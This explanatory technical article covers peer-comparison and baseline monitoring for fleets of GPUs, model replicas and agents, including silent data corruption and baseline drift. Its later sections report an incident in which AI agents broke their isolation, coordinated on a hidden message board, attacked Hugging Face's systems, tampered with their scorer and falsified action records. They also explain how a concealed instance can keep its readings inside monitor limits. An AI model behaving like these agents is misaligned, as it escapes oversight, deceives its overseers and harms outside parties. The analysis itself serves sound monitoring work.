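Minder must raise almost no false alarms because it runs so often. A job has about two faults a day, but Minder checks it about 180 times. At 88% recall, 90% precision in daily use allows only about one false alarm per 1,000 checks. Without the four-minute rule, brief fluctuations triggered alerts and made Minder's overall results worse.

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Return to the 20,000 tests per window from the section on thresholds, each with a 0.27% false-alarm rate, and suppose that a fault pushes its statistic past the limit in 90% of windows. If windows are independent, different persistence rules give these results:

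| Rule | False alarms per 20,000 tests | Chance of catching the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One window | 54 | 90% |
| Three windows in a row | 0.0004 | 73% |
| Two of the last three windows | 0.4 | 97% |

Requiring two of three windows catches more faults than a single window does and removes over 99% of the false alarms. Requiring a longer unbroken run is much stricter. Minder's four-minute run contains 30 non-overlapping eight-second windows, and a fault that crosses the limit in 90% of independent windows would cross it in all 30 only 4% of the time. Minder's rule therefore suits faults with a continuous effect. Most of ByteDance's faults produced abnormal readings for more than five minutes before the job stopped, so there is little room to wait longer than four minutes.

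Real windows are not independent. A persistence rule removes jitter but not stable differences between healthy instances. If 20 healthy machines always run hot because of their location, they will meet the condition of any persistence rule and raise 20 false alarms indefinitely, which is a sign that the peer group is wrong.

### Guard: why a flag needs a second check

Amazon's Guard, which Liu and colleagues describe, also compares machines within one training job. It flags a machine only if several metrics deviate from those of its peers over consecutive windows. Liu and colleagues do not specify whether the peer baseline is a mean, a median or something else, nor do they give the window length or the deviation threshold.

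Guard relies mainly on the time per training step and uses hardware readings as support. If a flagged machine has no visible effect on the job, it keeps running under closer observation. If there is a sustained slowdown of about 10%, the operator replaces the machine at the next checkpoint, when the job saves its state. At 20% or more, Guard restarts the job immediately with another machine.

Checking step time helps avoid being misled by some hardware readings. When a GPU's network adapter fails, the communication software sends that GPU's traffic through another GPU's adapter, which then carries twice as much. Comparing traffic across adapters would flag both the broken adapter and the healthy one that took over its work.

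Guard's published false positive rate is 12.4% and its false negative rate is 7.8%. If 1% of 1,000 machines are faulty, Guard would flag 132 machines, of which nine would be faulty, a precision of about 7%. Replacing every flagged machine would mean discarding about 13 healthy machines for each faulty one. This calculation assumes that the published rates describe Guard's online check alone, which is not clear from the paper.

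A second check can be slower and more accurate because it covers only the 132 flagged machines. Guard takes a flagged machine out of service and runs a *sweep*, a one-to-two-hour test under sustained load. The sweep measures the speed of each GPU and of the links between them, then runs a small training job with another machine. Testing 132 machines takes 132 to 264 machine-hours, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 for the whole fleet.

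The sweep must rarely fail healthy machines. If it fails all nine faulty machines but also 10% of the healthy ones it tests, final precision is 43%. Precision rises to 60% if it fails 5% of the healthy machines, and to 88% if it fails 1%. The two checks must also make different mistakes, because retesting a healthy machine in the same hot corner would only repeat the false alarm.

Better offline testing seems to have made failures much less frequent at Amazon. With an early version of the offline sweep, jobs ran for an average of 8.1 hours between failures. Adding online monitoring increased this to 9.2 hours, and an improved sweep increased it to 16.7. These figures come from production jobs, so other changes on the cluster may have contributed.

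Guard also has a persistence rule for repairs, under which a person marks a machine for replacement if it enters the repair process three times in a week. The risk to healthy machines depends on how often the earlier checks send them to repair by mistake. If 12.4% of healthy machines entered the process by chance each day, independently, about 4.5% would reach three entries within a week. At 2% a day, only about 0.03% would.

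### When peers should agree exactly

*Silent data corruption* occurs when hardware returns a wrong result without raising an error. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected such errors into training and found that some looked like harmless numerical noise, while others made the loss spike or diverge.

Comparing ordinary telemetry doesn't reveal the faults that cause silent data corruption (SDC). In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found that their performance counters, memory-error counts, clock speeds and temperatures looked the same as those of healthy GPUs. Neither a median-based nor a mean-based rule can flag a GPU whose readings look normal. One GPU was a partial exception, because it took 50 times as long as it should have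 for one kind of high-precision multiplication, and timing that operation would have exposed it.

Standard stress tests also often miss defective GPUs, because many of them made errors only in particular operations and on particular numbers. One multiplied matrices correctly except when the inputs fell within certain ranges. In ByteDance's experience, synthetic tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs. Defects can also develop late, so a GPU from a trusted baseline may no longer belong in it. A quarter of the defects appeared in testing before deployment, and 40% appeared about a year after deployment.

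Zheng and colleagues therefore compare results instead of telemetry. Two healthy GPUs that perform the same calculation on the same inputs, in the same order, should produce identical bits, so a single differing bit is evidence of a fault. The operator doesn't need to estimate a centre, spread or cut-off.

Exact comparison needs a much stricter definition of a peer, because computers round after each addition and the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and so does adding another 0.004. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. A change in network layout can alter the order in which machines add up their results. Moving a job from 128 GPUs to 64 changed the training loss more than a defective GPU did.

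In production training, ByteDance removes these differences by fixing the random seeds, the order of additions and the order of messages. This changed the time per step by less than 0.01%. It also reduced debugging time by 70% because engineers could repeat a run exactly.

The diagnosis starts when a job behaves suspiciously, for example when its loss jumps. Zheng and colleagues' system, SDCHunter, then works as follows:

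1. It splits the job's machines into two replicas and gives both the same data that the job was processing.
2. It computes a *hash*, a short number that almost certainly changes if any bit of the data changes, wherever one pipeline stage passes results to the next.
3. It compares the hashes of the two replicas. A mismatch narrows the search to a small group of machines, and the job resumes without them.
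4. It repeats the calculation on the suspect group and a healthy group, compares hashes layer by layer and traces the first mismatch to one GPU.

Hashing only between stages adds less than 4% to the running time. Checking after every operation would add 684%, so SDCHunter runs detailed checks only on the small suspect group.

SDCHunter has found 40 defective GPUs in production. In tests, it found all the confirmed cases, while standard hardware tools found 30% and monitoring the loss and gradients found 25%. These tests excluded cases that no method could confirm. SDCHunter also found 91% of artificial errors.

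When two replicas disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which, so SDCHunter adds a third replica on spare machines. Exact matching can sometimes work even without a healthy majority. If three of five replicas make different errors and the other two agree, the match identifies the healthy replicas, whereas three faulty instances out of five can make a median wrong. But if all replicas make the same error, they agree and the check passes. Zheng and colleagues then have to use machines already known to be good.

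*Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* uses such a trusted baseline from the start, running the same training on defective and healthy hardware and measuring the difference.

Intermittent faults are the main difficulty in finding faulty GPUs by replaying work. Some of ByteDance's GPUs made an error in every replay of the work that had exposed them, and others in as few as one in 100 million. If replays are independent and each triggers the error with probability p, a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 3/p replays, which is 300 when p is 1% and 300 million at the lowest rate. A persistence rule would be useless for such rare errors because they are absent from almost every replay.

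### Checking every step of training

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, another ByteDance system, which checks for corruption continuously instead of waiting for a job to behave abnormally. In 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure.

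One of AEGIS's methods uses calculations that training repeats anyway. To save memory, training software discards some intermediate results and recomputes them later. AEGIS stores a compact fingerprint of the original result and compares it with a fingerprint of the recomputed one. The GPU is in effect its own peer, so hardware and workload are the same on both sides of the comparison.

Recomputation misses a GPU that makes exactly the same error both times. Lei and colleagues report that none of their incidents repeated on every run, but a check that depends on disagreement between runs would find mostly incidents that don't repeat every time. Zheng and colleagues found GPUs that failed on every replay, and recomputation would miss those if the wrong result was identical each time.

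The other method checks matrix multiplication with sums. Take

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], AB = [19 22; 43 50]

where semicolons separate the rows. The rows of AB add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by those two sums also gives 41 and 93. The second calculation is much cheaper for large matrices, and an error in one entry of AB would make the sums differ.

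Rounding makes the sums differ slightly even on healthy hardware. Because training uses numbers with few digits, these differences can hide a real error. AEGIS therefore reads the sums from inside the GPU's calculation, before the final rounding. In tests with injected errors, the errors had to be roughly 10,000 times as large for similar detection when the sums were read after that rounding.

AEGIS still needs a threshold for the difference that remains. It doubles the threshold after a suspicious result and lowers it gradually when there are none. Since a suspicious difference may come from ordinary rounding, AEGIS repeats the calculation when the GPU is idle and reports a fault only if the bits differ. As in Guard, a statistical check that takes little compute selects the cases for a more reliable check.

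Lei and colleagues looked for missed faults by repeating whole training tasks and investigating unexpected failures. They found one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that AEGIS doesn't check. They say they can't rule out others, since rare silent errors are hard to observe by any method.

### A quantile baseline in production

AEGIS also compares peers statistically to catch deviations too small to trigger the exact check. After each step, it takes the GPUs that perform the same operation on different portions of the data and uses the 90th percentile of their checksum differences as a baseline. It issues a warning if one GPU exceeds that baseline by a very large factor.

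A single extreme value in a large group can't move the 90th percentile far, although it could greatly distort a mean. But the percentile is reliable only while fewer than about 10% of the values are abnormally high, compared with 50% for the median. In a group of 16, two GPUs with equally large errors can raise the baseline enough to hide both.

This comparison produced 21 warnings during the deployment. Eleven came from GPUs that engineers later confirmed as faulty. Six came from one GPU that remained highly suspicious but passed every offline test. Three came from different GPUs during the warm-up phase at the start of training, when even healthy GPUs produce unusual values. The confirmed share is 52%, or 81% if the suspicious GPU is counted as faulty. That is high for a heuristic, but the factor required for a warning is so large that only extreme deviations trigger one.

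None of these production studies compares a median baseline with a mean baseline on the same faults. For most of ByteDance's faults, the comparison would probably show little difference, because one faulty machine among hundreds barely affects either baseline. Small jobs and faults that hit several machines would be more informative. The switch reboot took about 5% of the machines offline, a level at which the median rule can in theory detect slightly smaller faults than the mean-and-variance rule. An operator could test whether that difference matters in practice by using measurements taken before the disturbance spread.

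## When most of the fleet is faulty or the baseline drifts

A peer baseline works without labels when faults are rare, independent and visible in the statistic. If few instances are faulty at any time and one fault doesn't make others likely, a faulty majority almost never occurs, so the median and the MAD describe the healthy instances. A fault that is visible in the statistic puts its instance outside the healthy range, and the rule flags it.

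For the twelve replicas, the first two premises make a faulty majority very unlikely. Suppose each replica has a 5% chance of being faulty on a given day, independently of the others. The chance that six or more are faulty, enough to break the median, is then about 1 in 90,000.

The argument fails if faults are independent but common. If each replica has a 40% chance of being faulty, six or more are faulty on a third of days. The customer-service agents that Naagarajan and Streif studied failed in about 90% of runs.

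It also fails if faults are rare but not independent. If each replica still has a 5% chance of being faulty, but a bad update also reaches all twelve on 1% of days, a faulty majority occurs on about 1% of days, roughly 900 times as often as before. A bigger fleet wouldn't help. With 100 replicas, independent faults would almost never produce a faulty majority, but the bad update would still produce one on 1% of days.

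### How a faulty majority reverses the flags

Suppose five healthy replicas refuse 1.8% to 2.2% of requests and seven faulty ones refuse 5.7% to 6.3%, both in steps of 0.1 points. The median is 5.75%, and the scaled MAD is 0.74 points. The last row of the table uses the ten healthy replicas from the original example as a trusted baseline, with a mean of 2.0% and a standard deviation of 0.18 points.

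| Rule | Scores of the healthy five | Scores of the faulty seven | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median and MAD, cut-off 3.5 | −5.3 to −4.8 | −0.1 to 0.7 | all five healthy |
| Mean and standard deviation, cut-off 3 | −1.2 to −1.0 | 0.7 to 1.0 | none |
| Trusted baseline, cut-off 3 | −1.1 to 1.1 | 20 to 24 | all seven faulty |

The median rule does more harm here than the mean-and-variance rule, which only misses the fault. The median rule flags the healthy replicas, so if software automatically removes flagged replicas from service, only faulty ones remain and the average refusal rate rises from 4.3% to 6.0%. A rule that flags only unusually high rates would not flag the healthy replicas, but it would not flag the faulty ones either.

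The reversal happens because the faulty replicas resemble each other. Suppose the seven faulty replicas had unrelated faults and refused 4%, 7%, 10%, 14%, 18%, 24% and 30% of requests. The median would be 5.5% and the scaled MAD 5.4 points, and the rule would flag only the replica at 30%. It would miss the other six faults but leave the healthy replicas in service.

Before acting on the flags, an operator can check two warning signs, though neither identifies the faulty group. The first is the number of flags. If each replica independently had a 5% chance of being faulty on a given day, five or more of the twelve would be faulty on only about one day in 5,400, so five flags suggest that an assumption is wrong. The second is the fleet median, which has risen from about 2% to 5.75%.

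### Why copies of a model fail together

Replicas of a model load the same weights and usually run the same sampling code, built by the same compiler and configured by the same team. A mistake in the weights, code, compiler or configuration can therefore reach every copy, whereas a loose cable or worn-out fan affects one machine. Two copies that receive the same difficult request are also likely to make the same mistake, because they do nearly the same calculation. If agents can communicate, faults can spread between them when one agent's output becomes another's input.

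Peer comparison is therefore good at finding faults in things that differ between instances, such as a chip or a network link, but poor at finding faults in things they share.

One of the bugs described in Anthropic's postmortem had been in shared software for months. In December 2024, engineers found that the company's TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they deployed a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper compiler bug, which sometimes made the software return completely wrong candidates for the next token. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could come and go depending on whether debugging tools were on, so a server could have the bug without showing it.

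### Faults that the tests didn't show

The routing bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, but its share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two bugs affected TPU servers for Anthropic's own API but did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI. Anthropic doesn't report what share of requests those two bugs affected, or what share of servers any of the three affected.

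These events count more against the premise that faults are visible than against the premise that most instances are healthy. Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Each bug also produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints looked like random degradation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. The bugs reached production even though Anthropic normally releases changes to small "canary" groups first.

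A rough calculation shows that a test of the whole service can easily miss such a fault. Suppose the service gives right answers to 90% of correctly routed requests and 80% of misrouted ones. The operator wants a 90% chance of detecting the drop and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| What the operator tests | Drop in accuracy | Questions needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole service, 0.8% misrouted | 0.08 points | 1.2 million |
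| Whole service, 16% misrouted | 1.6 points | 3,200 |
| Only the servers that receive misrouted requests | 10 points | 100 |

Testing servers separately is therefore much more sensitive, but the operator also has to choose the right servers to compare. If all the servers configured for very long inputs handle short requests equally badly, comparing them with one another won't reveal the fault. Comparing them with standard servers could, but stratifying by configuration, which is normally good practice, would prevent that comparison.

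How widespread a fault appears also depends on whether requests or users are counted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the incident had at least one message misrouted, although the share of requests misrouted never exceeded 16% in any hour.

### Seven hundred agents out of twelve hundred, or out of tens of thousands

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to exchange messages, and some later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined the agents' records on OpenAI's premises. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the main unsanctioned message board and that about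 700 of them joined the attack.

The attacking agents made up 58% of the 1,200, more than the median can tolerate. If an operator had compared the agents on a statistic that the attack changed, the median value would have been typical of an attacking agent, and the rule might have flagged the agents that stayed out. This example is hypothetical, since neither METR nor OpenAI reports a monitor that compared agents with one another.

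The percentage of faulty agents also depends on which agents count as peers. The 1,200 are only those that used the message board, but the evaluation launched tens of thousands. Among 20,000 agents, the 700 that joined the attack would be 3.5%, which a median rule tolerates easily. But if using the board was a fault, none of the 1,200 was healthy, including the 500 or so that didn't join the attack. The percentage also depends on the time window, because by the afternoon of 11 July the vast majority of agents then active on the board were taking part.

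The agents' behaviour was far from independent, because shared weights, similar inputs and communication all pushed them in the same direction. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran the same internal research model. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), yet 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from that set. Agents with unsolvable tasks looked for other ways to succeed, and messages from other agents drew them further from their assignments.

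This makes it hard to choose a peer group. Agents with solvable tasks are poor peers for agents with unsolvable ones, because the work differs. But a group of only agents with unsolvable tasks would probably have contained a much larger share of faulty agents.

OpenAI traced the activity after a security tool raised an alert on 19 July about unusual calls to its identity systems. It also reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model. During training, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed fairly constant, while the rate of more serious cases rose sharply. A monitor could have shown this rise by counting the serious cases separately instead of counting all unauthorised messages together, provided that its baseline hadn't risen too.

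### Baselines that follow a fault

Baselines built from history usually have to change with the workload. A common method is an exponentially weighted average, which moves a fixed fraction α of the way towards each new reading:

new baseline = (1 − α) × old baseline + α × reading

Suppose a replica normally refuses 2.0% of requests, α is 0.1 per day, and the operator flags any reading more than 0.63 percentage points from the baseline. That threshold is about 3.5 standard deviations if daily readings vary by 0.18 points. A fault then adds b points to the refusal rate each day. The baseline rises each day by α times the gap between it and the reading, so the gap settles at b/α, where the baseline rises as fast as the refusal rate.

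If the fault adds 0.02 points a day, the gap settles at 0.2 points, well within the limit. After 200 days the replica refuses 6.0% of requests, and the rule has raised at most a few alarms that look like ordinary noise. A peer baseline would catch this fault in a single replica, because the other eleven haven't moved, but it would also miss the fault if all twelve drifted together.

A sudden fault triggers an alarm at once, but the baseline then moves toward the faulty level. After a jump from 2.0% to 6.0%, the gap between the replica and the baseline shrinks by a tenth each day and falls within the limit after 18 days. The alarm then stops, even if nobody has repaired the replica.

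An operator can prevent this by updating the baseline only with readings that look normal. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to protect the software that tracks objects across a car's camera images, which an attacker can overload with false objects. The monitor compares each video frame with earlier frames from the same camera, using a weighted average for the centre and the MAD for the spread. The baseline starts with trusted data. After that, a frame can update it only if the frame's anomaly score is within the threshold and none of the system's fixed workload caps has been reached.

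In the refusal example, a gate at 0.63 points has these effects:

| Change in refusal rate | Baseline updated with every reading | Baseline updated only with normal-looking readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden fault, 2.0% to 6.0% | Alarm stops after 18 days | Alarm lasts until repair |
| Intended policy change, 2.0% to 3.0% | Alarm stops after 5 days | Alarm lasts until someone resets the baseline |
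| Fault that grows by 0.02 points a day | Hardly any alarms | Hardly any alarms |

The gate fixes the first case, but it blocks the legitimate change in the second. It does nothing about slow faults, because each reading looks normal when it arrives. Gu and colleagues claim only that their gate limits contamination by obvious attacks, and they did not test attacks designed to evade the monitor.

In one of their tests, the gate must have closed completely. With the strictest of four thresholds, the system reached a workload cap on every frame of normal video, so by its own rule no frame could update the baseline. With the default threshold, it reached a cap on 11.2% of frames. The strictest threshold also lowered the tracking accuracy score from 57.6% to 17.4%, but Gu and colleagues trace that loss to a rule that deleted newly detected objects. Changing that rule restored the score to 57.0%,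 so the experiment shows that a lock-out can happen but not that it does harm.

Repeated updates can also make a gate too narrow. Suppose the operator admits only readings within two standard deviations of the mean and repeatedly recomputes the standard deviation from them. Removing the tails of a normal distribution lowers its standard deviation by 12%, which narrows the gate and removes more of the tails. The estimate settles at about 73% of the true value, and the rule flags 15% of healthy readings instead of 4.6%. With a gate at 3.5 standard deviations, the effect is negligible.

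### Faults hidden within the normal spread

Slow faults go undetected by accident, whereas an instance under an attacker's control, or an agent trying to avoid detection, may keep its readings within the limits on purpose. No threshold can flag those readings, but an operator can limit how far such an instance moves the threshold.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector that flags a reading more than a distance r from a mean and updates the mean with the readings it accepts. With a weighted average like the one above, an accepted reading can move the mean by at most αr, so the number of readings needed to shift the mean grows in proportion to the shift. When α is 0.01, a shift of 5r takes at least 500 readings. If the mean instead includes all past data, each new reading counts for less, and the number needed grows exponentially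 with the shift. Starting from a mean of 100 readings, a shift of 5r then takes about 14,700 more. However, Kloft and Laskov note that a baseline with unlimited memory adapts poorly to legitimate changes.

They also prove that the shift has a strict upper limit if the attacker supplies only a limited share of the data, or if the operator limits the false-alarm rate. A simple balance explains the first result. Let a share ν of the accepted readings come from the concealed source, each at most r from the mean, while the healthy readings keep pulling the mean back to its old position. If the detector accepts all healthy readings, the two effects cancel when the shift reaches

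rν/(1 − ν)

For one source in twelve, this is 0.09r. For half of the data, it is r.

Faulty instances can also escape a baseline built on the median and the MAD. By the earlier calculation, when a fifth of a large fleet is faulty on the high side, faulty instances can lie up to 5.2 healthy standard deviations above the healthy mean without being flagged. How much damage they can do within that range depends on the statistic being monitored. One harmful action in 10,000 requests would hardly change an average refusal rate or token count, so a baseline for those statistics couldn't reveal it.

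Distributed learning has a similar problem. Many workers send proposed updates for one shared model, and robust aggregation methods, such as medians and trimmed means, limit the influence of faulty workers. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small, carefully chosen changes by 20% of the workers could evade the defences of the time and reduce an image classifier's accuracy by 50%. Small shifts are more dangerous in training than in monitoring, because they accumulate in the model over many updates, while a peer baseline is recalculated in each window.

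These limits hold only if the readings are genuine. METR found falsified records of agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though the falsifications were all small-scale and easy to spot. OpenAI says none of the falsification attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors and graders ultimately receive. An operator can reduce this risk by computing statistics from records that the instances don't have permission to write.

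### References from outside the fleet

If most instances share a fault, the operator needs to compare them with something that doesn't have the fault. The operator has several options, each with a drawback.

**Fixed reference tests** give every instance the same tasks and compare the results with known answers, so they work even if the whole fleet is faulty. After its incidents, Anthropic developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken implementations more reliably, and planned to run quality evaluations continuously on production systems. The tests take computing time and find only the faults that their tasks trigger. The tests themselves can also be wrong, as the 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks suggest. Capable agents may also try to manipulate the test instead of doing the task. According to METR, the agents' largest joint projects were attempts to fool or tamper with the automated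 scorer.

A trusted baseline would have flagged all seven faulty replicas in the reversed example, but after an intended change it would flag the whole updated fleet until someone certified new reference instances.

Another option is to keep a few *known-good canary instances* on older, thoroughly tested software and give them a random share of live traffic. This is the reverse of a canary release, which tries new software on a small group. The canaries see the same changes in traffic as the rest of the fleet, so they help to distinguish the effects of a news story from those of a bad update. Because their share of traffic is small, they are slow to reveal mild faults in the fleet. With 1,000 answers a day and a true refusal rate of 2%, a canary's daily rate has a standard deviation of about 0.44 points. That is precise enough to show within a day that a fleet at 6% has a problem, but a fleet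 at 2.3% would take about 20 days to stand out by three standard deviations.

Canaries also take up capacity, and their old software may lack security fixes. They can miss faults that depend on load. The compiler bug at Anthropic appeared only at certain batch sizes, so a lightly used server might never have shown it with either old or new software.

**Comparison across software versions** uses information beyond the refusal rates. Suppose the five replicas near 2% run the old version and the seven near 6% run the new one. If the version made no difference, there would be a 1 in 792 chance that the five old-version replicas had the five lowest rates. The version is therefore a likely cause, although someone still has to decide whether the change was intended. The comparison requires the operator to release updates gradually and maintain two versions for a time, and it can't reveal a bug that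 both versions contain.

Comparing hardware platforms works the same way. Anthropic's two TPU bugs didn't affect Bedrock or Vertex AI, so giving the same prompts to all three services might have revealed a difference. Different chips round differently, so the operator couldn't use the hash checks used in training and would have to compare answer quality or token probabilities, which requires many samples.

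For agents, the reference can also be a written set of rules. OpenAI now uses models to check agents' reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating and attempts to get around security. OpenAI estimated afterwards that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Such monitoring requires reading very long records, and people have to respond to the alerts. A security tool flagged suspicious network activity on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.
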